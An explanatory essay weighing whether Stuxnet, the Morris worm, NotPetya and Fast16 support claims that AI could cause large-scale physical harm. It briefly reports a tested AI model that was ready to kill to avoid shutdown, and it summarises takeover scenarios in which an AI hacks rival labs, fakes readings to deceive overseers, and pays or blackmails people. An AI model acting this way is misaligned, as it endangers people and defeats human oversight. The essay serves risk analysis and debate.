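# Stuxnet, NotPetya and other cyber incidents as evidence that software can cause large-scale physical harm

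## The argument and the terms it uses

Software has wrecked machines, cut off electricity and disrupted hospitals. The best-known cases are Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that destroyed uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran; the blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016; and WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread around the world in 2017. People who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous cite these incidents to answer the common objection that an AI is only a program, that a program cannot touch anything, and that anyone who dislikes what it does can switch it off.

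Briggs states the objection most plainly in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*. An official at the AI company Anthropic had publicly agreed that, in testing, the company's model Claude was ready to kill someone to avoid a shutdown. Briggs asks how a computer model could do that, whether by flashing the screen until a viewer has a seizure or by emailing an address to hitmen. He argues that people can always pull the plug, and that the resulting disruption would resemble the outages they already live through.

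SE Gyges made a similar case in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (November 2026), for readers who feared that the power grid was about to fail. The fear came from more than a week of failures in the United States, including a daylong Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to flights, which Skinner (2026) describes in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*. Officials had found no evidence that anyone had coordinated the failures or meant harm. SE Gyges argues that an AI needs electricity, hardware and maintenance from people around the clock, and that essential equipment mostly has no internet connection and sits behind a fence and an armed guard. Live Science's opinion piece *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* adds that an AI also needs cooling, specialised chips and supply chains.

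The objection therefore combines three claims that can be true or false separately: that a program lacks the means to act on physical things, that people can stop it in time, and that the equipment that matters is out of its reach. Stuxnet is relevant to the first and third claims, but much less to whether people could have stopped it.

### The reply from real incidents

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a short version of the reply in *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* The article lists seven ways an AI might gain power over people, adapted from a draft report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The first is hacking, and the article cites Stuxnet, which reached centrifuges that had no internet connection, and the 2016 blackout in Ukraine. It argues that since people did this with human abilities, a highly advanced AI could probably "systematically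 hack almost any system on Earth". This conclusion extrapolates from the two incidents, which show that skilled people got into two kinds of well-defended system. The claim about almost any system also depends on an assumption about how far AI abilities will rise.

David Wood, a writer on future technology, argues in *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* (2023) that sceptics keep attacking assumptions that concern about such a catastrophe doesn't depend on, such as machine consciousness or the continuation of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). He proposes five conditions that would be enough: the software can influence events in the world, directly or through people; it has access to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm humans; it operates in ways that people might fail to understand or foresee; it can anticipate human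 countermeasures and act against them; and it moves fast or stealthily enough to do catastrophic damage before anyone switches it off.

Wood deliberately writes "software" where others write "AI". Sceptics can endlessly dispute whether a system is intelligent, but nobody denies that software exists and does harm when it has bugs or is hacked. His examples of software with effects in the world are Stuxnet and WannaCry. He then shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to show that all such software will stay reliably constrained, stay within human understanding, fail to predict what people will do, or choose to spare them. He does not list access to dangerous machinery among the points a sceptic might contest, and treats the incidents as having settled it. The incidents don't support his condition about countermeasures, though a reader replied under the post that this condition may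 be unnecessary, since an AI could launch fifty plans at once and need only one or two to succeed.

The third text, *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, is a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Its title contrasts the Iranian incident with the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. The post responds to several public sceptics, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who saw no plausible path from current AI to human extinction. It traces their doubt to the common thought that "computers don't have arms and legs so they can't hurt us". In the post's scenario, an AI quietly takes over the company that hosts it, hacks rival laboratories, encourages everyone to automate their economies and armies, and strikes once people no longer understand what the machines are doing.

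Stuxnet appears twice in that story. The post cites the damage Stuxnet did in secret as grounds for thinking that an AI could hack rival laboratories and alter their models, and the false readings it put on technicians' screens as a model for deceiving human overseers. Drones, robots and an engineered virus do the killing in the story. One commenter responded that if the AI needs robot factories and virus laboratories to do harm, people can stay safe by keeping control of them, whatever happens to the software. The three texts cite much the same history but use it to illustrate different capabilities: access to defended systems in 80,000 Hours, effects in the physical world in Wood, and covert sabotage in the LessWrong post.

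### Terms and grades of harm

Writers on these incidents use a small technical vocabulary, not always consistently. The words have the following meanings throughout.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Software written to act on a computer against its owner's wishes | A "free game" that copies the player's saved passwords |
| Worm | Malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help | A program that crosses an office network overnight, while nobody is at a desk |
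| Exploit | Code that uses a flaw in other software to gain access or control | The digital counterpart of a bent wire that opens one make of padlock |
| Payload | The part of malware that does the intended harm, as distinct from the part that spreads it | The crates on a lorry, as distinct from its engine and wheels |
| Wiper | Malware whose payload destroys data so that nobody can recover it from the machine | A program that overwrites every photograph on a laptop, so that only copies kept elsewhere survive |
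| Industrial control system | The computers and devices that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and centrifuges | The controller that starts the pumps at a town waterworks when the tank runs low |
| Air gap | The absence of any network connection between a system and the internet | A laptop that never goes online and gets its files from a memory stick |
| Author's control | The ability of whoever released a program to limit, stop or recall it | What the sender of an embarrassing email loses on pressing "send" |
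| AI agent | An AI model connected to tools that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal | An assistant that, asked for a weekend away, compares trains, picks a hotel and pays |

The glossary of CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, describes an air gap as a separation across which data moves only by hand, under human control. An air gap in this sense stops network traffic but not what a person carries in, which limits the comfort SE Gyges can take from equipment being off the internet. NIST, the US standards institute, defines malware by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. This definition doesn't cover harm to a pump or a patient, so a program can be severe as malware without supporting a claim about physical damage.

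IEEE, the engineers' professional body, explains that a virus has to attach itself to an existing program or file to spread, while a worm runs on its own. The industrial-security standard reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Worm* requires a worm to be able to put a complete working copy of itself on other machines. 80,000 Hours calls Stuxnet a virus, but it is a worm, as Wood says.

"Physical harm" needs dividing up, because a good deal of loose argument comes from sliding between its kinds. It has three grades here:

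- **Interruption of a physical service.** The lights go out or the trams stop, and everything works again once the operators restore it.
- **Damage to equipment.** A motor burns out, and someone has to repair or replace it.
- **Injury or death.**

Financial loss is a separate count. A company can lose a fortune to a wiper while every machine it owns keeps turning.

The distinction between interruption and damage follows existing usage. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, a conference paper on AI and cyber conflict, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) note that officials class a six-hour power cut as "disruption" and a destroyed substation as "damage". They think this habit leads governments to undervalue outages, which have real economic costs. The concern is reasonable, since a week without heating in January could hurt more people than one ruined transformer. The grades classify harm by kind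 and do not measure its size. *The End of the Gray Zone?* also reviews past cases, from Stuxnet to the Russian attacks on power grids, and concludes that their effects were often temporary and reversible.

### Five premises

None of the three texts sets out step by step how the incidents lead to a conclusion about AI. Doing so requires five premises.

1. Code can damage physical things.
2. Code can spread beyond its author's control.
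3. The harm can be large.
4. One program can do all three.
5. An autonomous AI could do so without human help.

The conclusion is that an autonomous AI could cause large-scale physical harm through software alone. "Software alone" means that the AI would act through computers that already run equipment, without human accomplices or robots of its own.

The first premise needs the least evidence, because one machine broken by code is enough. Stuxnet is the standard case. The second premise, about spread, requires a program that its author could no longer limit or recall. People usually cite the Morris worm of 1988, which ran through the early internet. When an author loses control of a worm, network operators elsewhere may still be able to stop it. A sceptic who talks about pulling the plug has those operators in mind too, so the premise is only a partial answer. The third premise depends on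 what "large" means and on what one counts. NotPetya, the usual example, is famous for its financial cost, which does not measure physical harm.

The famous cases support premise four less readily. Stuxnet illustrates physical damage, the Morris worm illustrates spread beyond its author's control, and NotPetya illustrates large harm, but together they do not show that any one program has all three properties. Similarly, some lorries carry forty tonnes and some cars exceed 300 kilometres an hour, but it does not follow that any vehicle does both.

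The properties may also conflict with each other. Bahrami and colleagues cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who holds that attackers who gain speed, intensity or control over the effects of a cyber operation tend to lose some of the other two. An attacker willing to give up control might therefore gain speed and intensity, which would support the argument. But breaking a particular kind of machine tends to require precision, which is hard to maintain in a program that nobody is steering. Bahrami and colleagues answer that the limits come from human operators, who can develop only so many targets and run only so many campaigns at once, and that AI will remove those limits.

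That answer leads to the fifth premise. Strictly speaking, the conclusion follows from that premise alone. The first four, which concern programs that people wrote, aimed and released, are reasons to believe it.

Direct evidence is beginning to appear. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. The models made 2,520 attempts to construct complete plans. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, three that the researchers placed at the frontier of capability succeeded between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time, and the best American model with freely downloadable weights succeeded 5.2% of the time. Frenos withheld the models' names, which makes the figures hard to check, and its business is defending against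 such attacks. The larger limitation is that the models only wrote plans and did not carry them out against a working plant, where equipment may respond unexpectedly.

"Without human help" is also ambiguous. SE Gyges points out that the AI systems that broke into real organisations in 2026 had been instructed to hack but hit the wrong targets, so people supplied the goal, if not the steps. Every AI also depends on electricity and hardware that people maintain, so the premise would plainly be false today if it required an AI to do without them. Wood's condition about speed is the more sensible reading, since it requires the software to keep running only until the damage is done. How long that takes depends on how much damage the argument requires.

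### What a single case can prove

The same examples are used to support two conclusions, a weak one that software can break things and endanger people, and a much stronger one that software alone could cause a catastrophe. One well-documented case of physical damage is enough to establish the weak conclusion and answer Briggs's question as he put it. The strong conclusion requires all five premises, and the harm in the third must be very large. Many people accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. The Live Science piece expects AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, banks and energy networks, with WannaCry as the likely pattern, but concludes that such attacks could do extraordinary financial damage "without being existential", partly because much of the world is only loosely connected to the systems that would fail.

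The incidents support the two versions differently because they are existence proofs, cases showing that something can happen. One person who has lived past 120 proves that people can, but an insurer can't infer from that case how many will, or whether anyone could reach 200. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of the form "a program cannot do X". Estimating frequency also requires knowing how many people tried, how many failed, and how many of the failures never became public. Estimating severity requires a reason to think that the next case could be much bigger than the last, and an explanation of what would make it bigger.

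GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that doing $100 billion of economic damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be roughly ten thousand times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. If disruption is measured as people multiplied by days, the scenario comes to 700 million person-days, and a ten-thousandth of that is 70,000, equivalent to a town of ten thousand losing power for a week. GovAI found that attackers are held back by their limited capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets at once, rather than by any single technical obstacle. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage looked qualitatively easier. Even the $100 billion scenario falls far short of the existential catastrophe that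 80,000 Hours has in mind.

The gap does not prove the sceptics right, because future incidents could be worse than any on record. Briggs also reasons from the record when he infers from past outages that people will cope with future ones. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* distinguished forecasting what will happen from "exploratory engineering", which means sketching something that could work, often on assumptions that almost nobody expects to hold. Such a sketch can be sound without being likely. The post's takeover story is exploratory engineering, so a reader who takes Stuxnet as evidence that the story is probable is confusing what could work with what is likely to happen.

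### Other answers to the same objection

Some of the best-known arguments for AI risk answer the "no hands" objection without relying on these incidents. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes essay by the philanthropist and AI commentator Holden Karnofsky, relies chiefly on how many AIs could run at once. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers used for training could then provide 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky grants that people could make things harder for hostile AIs by shutting down servers. But he argues that so many AIs could earn money, recruit human allies to rent property and machines for them, and disguise what they were doing on a company's own servers. He treats hacking as one tool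 among many and doesn't use Stuxnet as evidence.

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies even less on the history of malware. In its account, an AI could pay, blackmail, trick or ask people to act for it, much as crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. It could also take over robots, or it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. The main route here is the hired human, which Briggs offered only as a joke in the example of the email to the hitmen. 80,000 Hours also lists six routes besides hacking.

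The wider case for AI risk could therefore still hold if the argument from cyber incidents failed completely, and would be only slightly stronger if that argument succeeded. It also faces separate objections, to which the damage to Iran's centrifuges is irrelevant. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the 80,000 Hours article, a critic argued that an AI which accumulated power slowly would run into rival AIs with other goals, and that one which came into the open today would lose a conventional war because it "needs electricity to live and we don't".

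## Damage to machines: Stuxnet

Stuxnet comes close to proving the first premise, that code can damage physical things. Analysts have reverse-engineered the program and know what it was designed to do to the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. They know less about the damage it did, because Iran has said little about it. The usual figure of 1,000 broken centrifuges is inferred from inspectors' counts.

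### Why a centrifuge is easy to break

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with less than one per cent of the lighter uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Most reactors and all uranium bombs need a higher share of uranium-235. To raise it, a plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it in a centrifuge, inside a tall, thin tube called a rotor. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the plant draws off the enriched gas nearer the centre. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next. A cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study by a German specialist in industrial control systems whose firm analysed Stuxnet's code.

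The rotor in Iran's IR-1 centrifuge has to spin extremely fast, about 1,064 times a second. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) explain in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that the rotor's aluminium wall then moves at roughly 334 metres a second and can withstand about 440 to 450. They wrote for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that tracks nuclear programmes. The stress in a spinning tube grows with the square of its speed, so a third more speed means about three-quarters more stress. As the rotor accelerates to its working speed, it also passes through several critical speeds at which it vibrates strongly and can break.

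Pressure matters because the machine works close to a vacuum. More gas in the rotor puts a heavier load on the wall, and at room temperature the gas turns solid at about 100 millibar, a tenth of ordinary air pressure. Iran's centrifuges broke often even without sabotage, at a rate of up to ten per cent a year according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors. The plant therefore had a protection system in which some valves cut off any centrifuge that began to vibrate and others released excess gas. Langner thinks Iran could not have kept enriching without this system, which was Stuxnet's first target.

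### How the program reached the rotors

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the program in. A Dutch mole installed it on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007, according to the journalist Kim Zetter's article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, published in Zero Day. Zetter attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Years later, analysts at the security company Symantec found a version from that period. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates it to November 2007 at the latest. This version spread only through project files for Step 7, the software engineers use to program Siemens controllers, which are small industrial computers that operate valves and motors. When an engineer opened an infected file, it infected the laptop, which could then pass the payload to a controller.

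The later version was much better at spreading. According to Symantec's main technical account, the *Stuxnet Dossier*, it could copy itself across local networks and through memory sticks, and it exploited four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. The earliest sample dates from June 2009. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Langner argues that the attackers relied on contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and unknowingly carried infected laptops and memory sticks past its guards. Symantec describes a similar route but labels its attack scenario as speculation.

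Once inside, the program looked for computers with Step 7 installed, then for particular Siemens controllers with particular equipment attached. One payload counted frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed. Albright and colleagues report that it acted only if it found at least 33 from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. The older payload waited for a rare combination of conditions in the plant.

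The two payloads attacked different weaknesses. The older one raised the gas pressure in a cascade by closing exit valves and keeping the relief valves shut while more gas flowed in. It did this in six of the 18 cascades that make up a module, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Before the attack, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it replayed to the control room in a loop during the attack. Symantec later confirmed that the readings were faked, according to The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011).

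Analysts disagree about how destructive this attack was meant to be. McDonald and colleagues say that closing the valves would have seriously damaged the centrifuges and the enrichment system as a whole. Langner points out that the code monitored the centrifuges closely and could stop before wrecking them. He thinks the attackers aimed to wear the rotors out early so that Iran's engineers would blame their own machines. He does not claim to know how many centrifuges the attack broke, if any.

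The newer payload changed the rotors' speed about once a month. It was programmed to first raise the speed to 1,410 turns a second during a 15-minute attack. About 27 days later, it was to slow the rotors almost to a standstill over 50 minutes, then speed them back up. Albright and colleagues doubt that the rotors reached either extreme. At the programmed rate of acceleration, they would have reached between 1,324 and 1,381 turns a second in 15 minutes, and the slowdown may have reduced their speed by fewer than 200 turns a second. These changes could still have broken rotors, because a rotor that reaches one of its critical speeds may break well below the speed its material could otherwise withstand.

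The looped recording, the best-known detail about Stuxnet, was used only in the pressure attack. Langner says the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet is that the speed attack used it. The speed attack, which coincided with the heavy losses, had a cruder disguise. The plant's own control code stopped running, so nothing updated the stored speed values, and any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the old ones. These would have looked right because the speed was normally constant. Langner adds that staff could have heard 164 rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The LessWrong post that used the false readings as a model for deceiving human overseers therefore drew on the pressure attack, which was more elaborate and whose results are unknown.

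### How many centrifuges broke

The estimate of 1,000 centrifuges comes from the IAEA's quarterly reports. Its inspectors recorded which cascades were enriching uranium, which were under vacuum without uranium (and usually spinning), and which Iran had disconnected. They did not examine broken rotors for signs of sabotage. Albright and colleagues compared the cascade counts over time and found the clearest change in a module called A26, which had 18 cascades.

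| Date | Enriching | Under vacuum, no uranium | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010. That is 11.5% of the 8,692 installed at the peak in November 2009. At an ordinary breakage rate of up to 10% a year, Iran would have lost at most about 870 machines in twelve months, and these losses came over a much shorter period.

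The repairs were fairly quick. By late May 2010 six of the 11 cascades, or 984 centrifuges, were under vacuum again. Most of the lost machines were not enriching at the time. Inspectors counted 24 cascades enriching across the plant in early November and 23 at the end of January, although Stuxnet may have broken a ninth of the centrifuges. Albright and colleagues suggest that the operators repaired the cascades in use first. The monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose over the winter and stayed at the higher level, although the plant later used more gas for each kilogram it produced.

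The timing is consistent with Stuxnet having caused the breakage. The first infections that Symantec traced date from June and July 2009, and the number of cascades enriching in A26 fell from 12 in June to six by November. The speeds in the code also match the IR-1 almost exactly. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, said that hostile software had created problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", but the head of the country's atomic energy organisation said that its experts had caught the virus before it did harm.

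The evidence also has gaps. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had the frequency converters that the code looked for, and they considered whether the centrifuges in A26 might have been badly made. Poor manufacturing would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing together. Langner warns that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected and that the problems in the 2009 reports could in theory have had another cause. Stuxnet remains the best explanation, and the premise holds even if it broke only a few of the thousand centrifuges.

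### How much time Iran lost

Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back by two years. He thinks that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have delayed it any longer, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 running and another 5,000 ready to start. This total roughly matches the number the inspectors counted as installed, so much of the reserve was probably already installed. He adds that an earthquake destroyed 4,000 centrifuges in Pakistan in 1981, and the country still built the bomb.

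In a February 2011 update quoted by Dawn, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded more modestly that Stuxnet had delayed the work at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow the plant's expansion, but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. A diplomat with access to confidential IAEA reports said that the Iranians had replaced broken machines quickly, according to Israel National News. However, the supply of materials for replacements may have been limited. According to Iran Times, the institute estimated in the update that Iran might have enough for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. With 9,000 installed, about 1,000 lost in routine operation and 1,000 lost to Stuxnet, it would have had enough left for between 1,000 and 4,000 more.

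The two verdicts partly measure different things. A country can enrich uranium at a steady rate while falling behind on plans for a bigger plant, and a bomb programme may depend on either. On both accounts, though, the setback was temporary, and the damage was small compared with what explosives did to the same site. An explosion and fire there in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*.

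In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, the political scientist Lindsay (2013) argues that Stuxnet supports the view that cyber capabilities marginally increase the power strong states have over weak ones. Lindsay also argues that the difficulty of turning code into a weapon makes attack harder and defence more feasible than people tend to think. Many commentators at the time had instead treated Stuxnet as a sign that weak attackers could now threaten strong states.

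### Was it the first?

McDonald and colleagues describe Stuxnet's damage to industrial machinery as "a first in the history of malware". Segal points out in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet* that people had already broken machines with code under controlled conditions. The best-known demonstration is the Aurora test of 2007, in which engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site, wrecked a large diesel generator. They sent commands that repeatedly disconnected the generator from the power grid and reconnected it while it was turning out of step with the grid's current. Each reconnection wrenched the generator back into step, until the machine shook, smoked and failed.

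Aurora is in one respect better evidence for the first premise than Stuxnet, because the engineers could watch the generator fail and nobody had to infer the cause from inspectors' counts three months apart. But the engineers chose the machine, controlled the equipment around it and had no guards to get past. Stuxnet is evidence that attackers can do something similar inside a plant whose owner is trying to keep them out.

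In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne publicly described a possible rival to Stuxnet's claim, a program called Fast16 whose oldest parts date from about 2005. One sign of its age is that it checks for the products of Sygate Technologies, a security firm that Symantec bought in August 2005 (The Hacker News, 2026). Fast16 falsified the results of engineering simulations. Symantec's *Fast16*, a follow-up analysis, found that it did so only in simulations of high-explosive detonations, and concluded that its purpose was almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research. David Albright, the physicist who had studied the Natanz losses, thinks the target was Iran.

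Fast16 probably does not replace Stuxnet as evidence that software can damage machines. It corrupted calculations, and Albright told Zero Day that he highly doubts the false results ended up in real devices and made anything explode. He expects that they wasted the engineers' time and damaged their confidence. Fast16 was also not much older than Stuxnet. According to Zero Day, the developers of Fast16 compiled the surviving copy in August 2005, Stuxnet's operators registered internet addresses for it that November, and a sabotage test with Stuxnet took place in the United States in early 2006.

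Stuxnet therefore remains the first program known to have broken machines, ahead of later cases such as the German steel mill and Triton, but that depends on what investigators have found. Somebody uploaded Fast16 to VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, in 2017. A SentinelOne researcher noticed it in 2019 and worked out its purpose only years later, with the help of AI. An older program that broke machines could be unnoticed in a similar archive, or its victims may have blamed the damage on poor maintenance.

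### What people supplied

Stuxnet could carry out its attack without outside instructions, which was necessary because the target computers probably could not reach its developers' servers. It was still not very self-sufficient, because people had spent several years beforehand settling almost everything that made the attack work.

Stuxnet's developers needed to know the plant in detail. Albright and colleagues observe that, if the target was Natanz, the developers knew which controllers and frequency converters it used, while the IAEA's inspectors did not. Langner also suggests that the intelligence was very detailed. Fast16 seems to have depended on similar knowledge. Its developers added support for up to ten versions of the simulation software, apparently out of sequence, and Zero Day reports that spies may have been telling them when the engineers changed versions.

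Langner argues that Stuxnet's developers must have tested the attacks on a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in speed and pressure. This inference fits Zero Day's account of the 2006 test, whose results went to President George W. Bush before he authorised the operation. Symantec estimates that developing Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers.

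Windows accepts certain low-level files if they carry a recognised company's digital signature, so the attackers used the signing certificates of two hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron. Symantec suspects that someone may have entered the two companies' premises, which are close together, to steal the certificates. The attackers also relied on a mole, who knowingly carried the program into the plant, and on contractors, who carried it in without knowing.

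Stuxnet's developers also changed their plans over time. They replaced the pressure attack with the speed attack in 2009, added better means of spreading, and released new versions in March and April 2010. In a later talk at the Hertie School, Lindsay described Stuxnet as one thread in a set of campaigns that unfolded over two decades. On this view, Stuxnet was a tool that people used and repeatedly revised as part of an intelligence operation. Because it broke machines only as part of that operation, it doesn't directly support the fifth premise, which is about an AI that acts without human help.

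It is harder to say how much of this work was necessary. Some of it kept the attack hidden, and an attacker who did not mind being caught could have skipped it. Langner writes that the pressure attack could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller if the attackers had let the gas turn solid, but that Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. He also argues that not every similar attack would need a state's resources. Enrichment plants are not sold as standard products, but power stations, substations and chemical plants use much the same equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an attacker could give up some precision and attack a larger number of easier targets.

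Lindsay stresses how hard the same attack was. The disagreement is about what would happen at other sites, and Stuxnet cannot settle it because the attackers targeted one unusual plant, had exceptional resources and held back. Because they held back, the figure of 1,000 centrifuges is a poor guide to the most damage such a program could do. A more violent version might still have failed, since safety systems outside Stuxnet's control might have saved many of the machines. It is also impossible to tell from the code whether an AI could take over the spying, testing and delivery.

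### Many infected computers, one damaged plant

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with connections from more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran and roughly 40,000 were elsewhere. The true total was higher, because the count covered only computers that could reach the worm's control servers.

According to Langner, contractors carried Stuxnet from Natanz to their other clients, whose own contractors carried it further, and remote connections between company networks eventually took it across continents. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let the worm escape when an engineer at Natanz connected a laptop to an infected controller, then took the laptop home and released the worm onto the internet. He says this cannot have happened, because an infected controller held only the payload and none of the code for spreading. The worm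 never tried random addresses on the internet, but it did report the computers it infected to its creators. Langner concludes from the reporting that they expected the worm to spread and accepted that it would. Albright and colleagues think the wider spread was unintentional.

Some of the infected computers crashed, according to Zero Day, and a small antivirus company in Belarus identified the worm in June 2010. The worm broke no machinery at these other sites because its payload stayed inactive unless it found the configuration it was written to target. A factory could have the same Siemens software, and even the same model of controller, and be in no danger. Accounts of Stuxnet often mention a built-in end date, which would limit how long the worm spread but cannot explain why the machinery was safe in 2010, when the worm was still active.

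The attackers had therefore limited the harm in advance, but this did not mean they could call the program back. Symantec lists a routine for removing Stuxnet from a Windows computer among the program's functions, but Langner found nothing in it that could disable the code on an infected controller. To stop the attack, the attackers would have had to ask the engineers at Natanz to reprogram their equipment. In August 2010 Iran blocked the connection to the control servers, and the attackers lost their remaining influence over the program there. What it could damage still depended on the choices they had made earlier about its target.

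Stuxnet's developers chose to let it spread widely. The 2007 version moved only through project files, and Fast16 checked that each new computer belonged to the local network before copying itself to it, according to Symantec. Langner suggests that the developers added self-replication to Stuxnet because they had lost their direct way into the plant. If so, they gave up some control over where the program went to keep a chance of reaching the centrifuges.

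The fourth premise is that one program can cause physical damage, escape its author's control and do large harm. Stuxnet both broke machines and escaped, so it comes closer to this than its usual pairing with the Morris worm suggests. But most of its spread seems to have come after the known damage. The March 2010 version accounts for 69% of the infections that Symantec traced, though that share may be too high because few early samples survive. By then, the 11 cascades in A26 had been out of action since at least the end of January.

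## Spread beyond the author's control: the Morris worm

The Morris worm of 1988 is better evidence than Stuxnet for the second premise, that code can spread beyond its author's control. Stuxnet's developers could not recall it, but they had decided in advance what it could break. The Morris worm's author built in no way to halt it, and the warning he tried to get out a few hours later reached almost nobody in time.

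### What the worm did

In 1988 the internet connected about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, laboratories and government agencies. At about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November, a program started running on a machine at Cornell University. It reached Stanford four hours later, and Berkeley, Princeton, Harvard and the weapons laboratory at Livermore by early morning. Its author was Robert T. Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell whose father was chief scientist at the US government's National Computer Security Center. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped to fight the worm, gives this timetable in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991).

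The worm could infect two makes of computer running Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. On each infected machine, it read files that listed other machines, then tried to enter those by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, or using arrangements that let users move between trusted machines without a password. Once it got in, a short starter program fetched the rest of the worm, and the new copy began looking for targets.

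Nothing in the program was designed to delete or alter files. Spafford points out that anyone able to write it could easily have added commands to do so. He also doubts that Morris released it by accident, because starting it took a complicated command and it hid itself once running. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes records from Cornell's mail system that also cast doubt on an accidental release. The records show somebody testing one of the break-in methods from 19 October.

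Morris refused to be interviewed by Cornell's commission, which could only speculate about his motive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*. The commission called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences", as quoted in Geymont (1989), *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible*. The federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 understood his aim as demonstrating how weak network security was. It also found that he had underestimated how often the worm would return to machines it had already infected.

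### Why copies piled up

Morris had tried to keep copies of the worm from piling up on the same machine. When one copy found another, the program picked one of the two at random to quit. But one copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped this check and kept running. Popular accounts often say instead that the worm re-infected one machine in seven, which would have been much milder. Spafford suggests that the exception may have been meant to stop administrators from running a fake copy that would trick the real ones into quitting. He thinks the exception was probably the main reason machines became overloaded.

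A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that *n* copies reach one machine, that each has a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check, and that the check works perfectly for the others. Those others eliminate one another until one is left. The expected number of copies still running is then

E(n) = n/7 + 1 − (1/7)ⁿ

The first term counts the copies that skip the check. The remaining terms give the probability that at least one copy that makes the check arrived, in which case exactly one such copy survives. One arrival leaves one copy running, seven leave about two, and 70 leave about 11, with no upper limit as more arrive. If every copy had made the check, only one would have kept running, however many arrived.

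A physics department machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempted infections from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m., or about 30 an hour. If all of them had succeeded, the machine would have had about 33 copies of the worm running by then.

Even that may be too low for the worst cases. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine (the number of processes waiting to run) was normally below ten, but it rose to 100 in about an hour. Under the formula, thirty successful infections in an hour would leave only about five copies. Some of the load came from other work that each infection set off, and Utah may have been hit more often than Chicago, but the check was probably failing as well.

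Eichin and Rochlis found several ways in which the worm's check for other copies on the same machine could fail. Copies that arrived within a few seconds of one another could miss each other, and the check could time out on a slow machine. Even a copy that was due to quit first collected its list of targets and tried a number of passwords. Running several copies slowed a machine down, which made the next copy more likely to stay. A machine with several copies also spread the worm faster.

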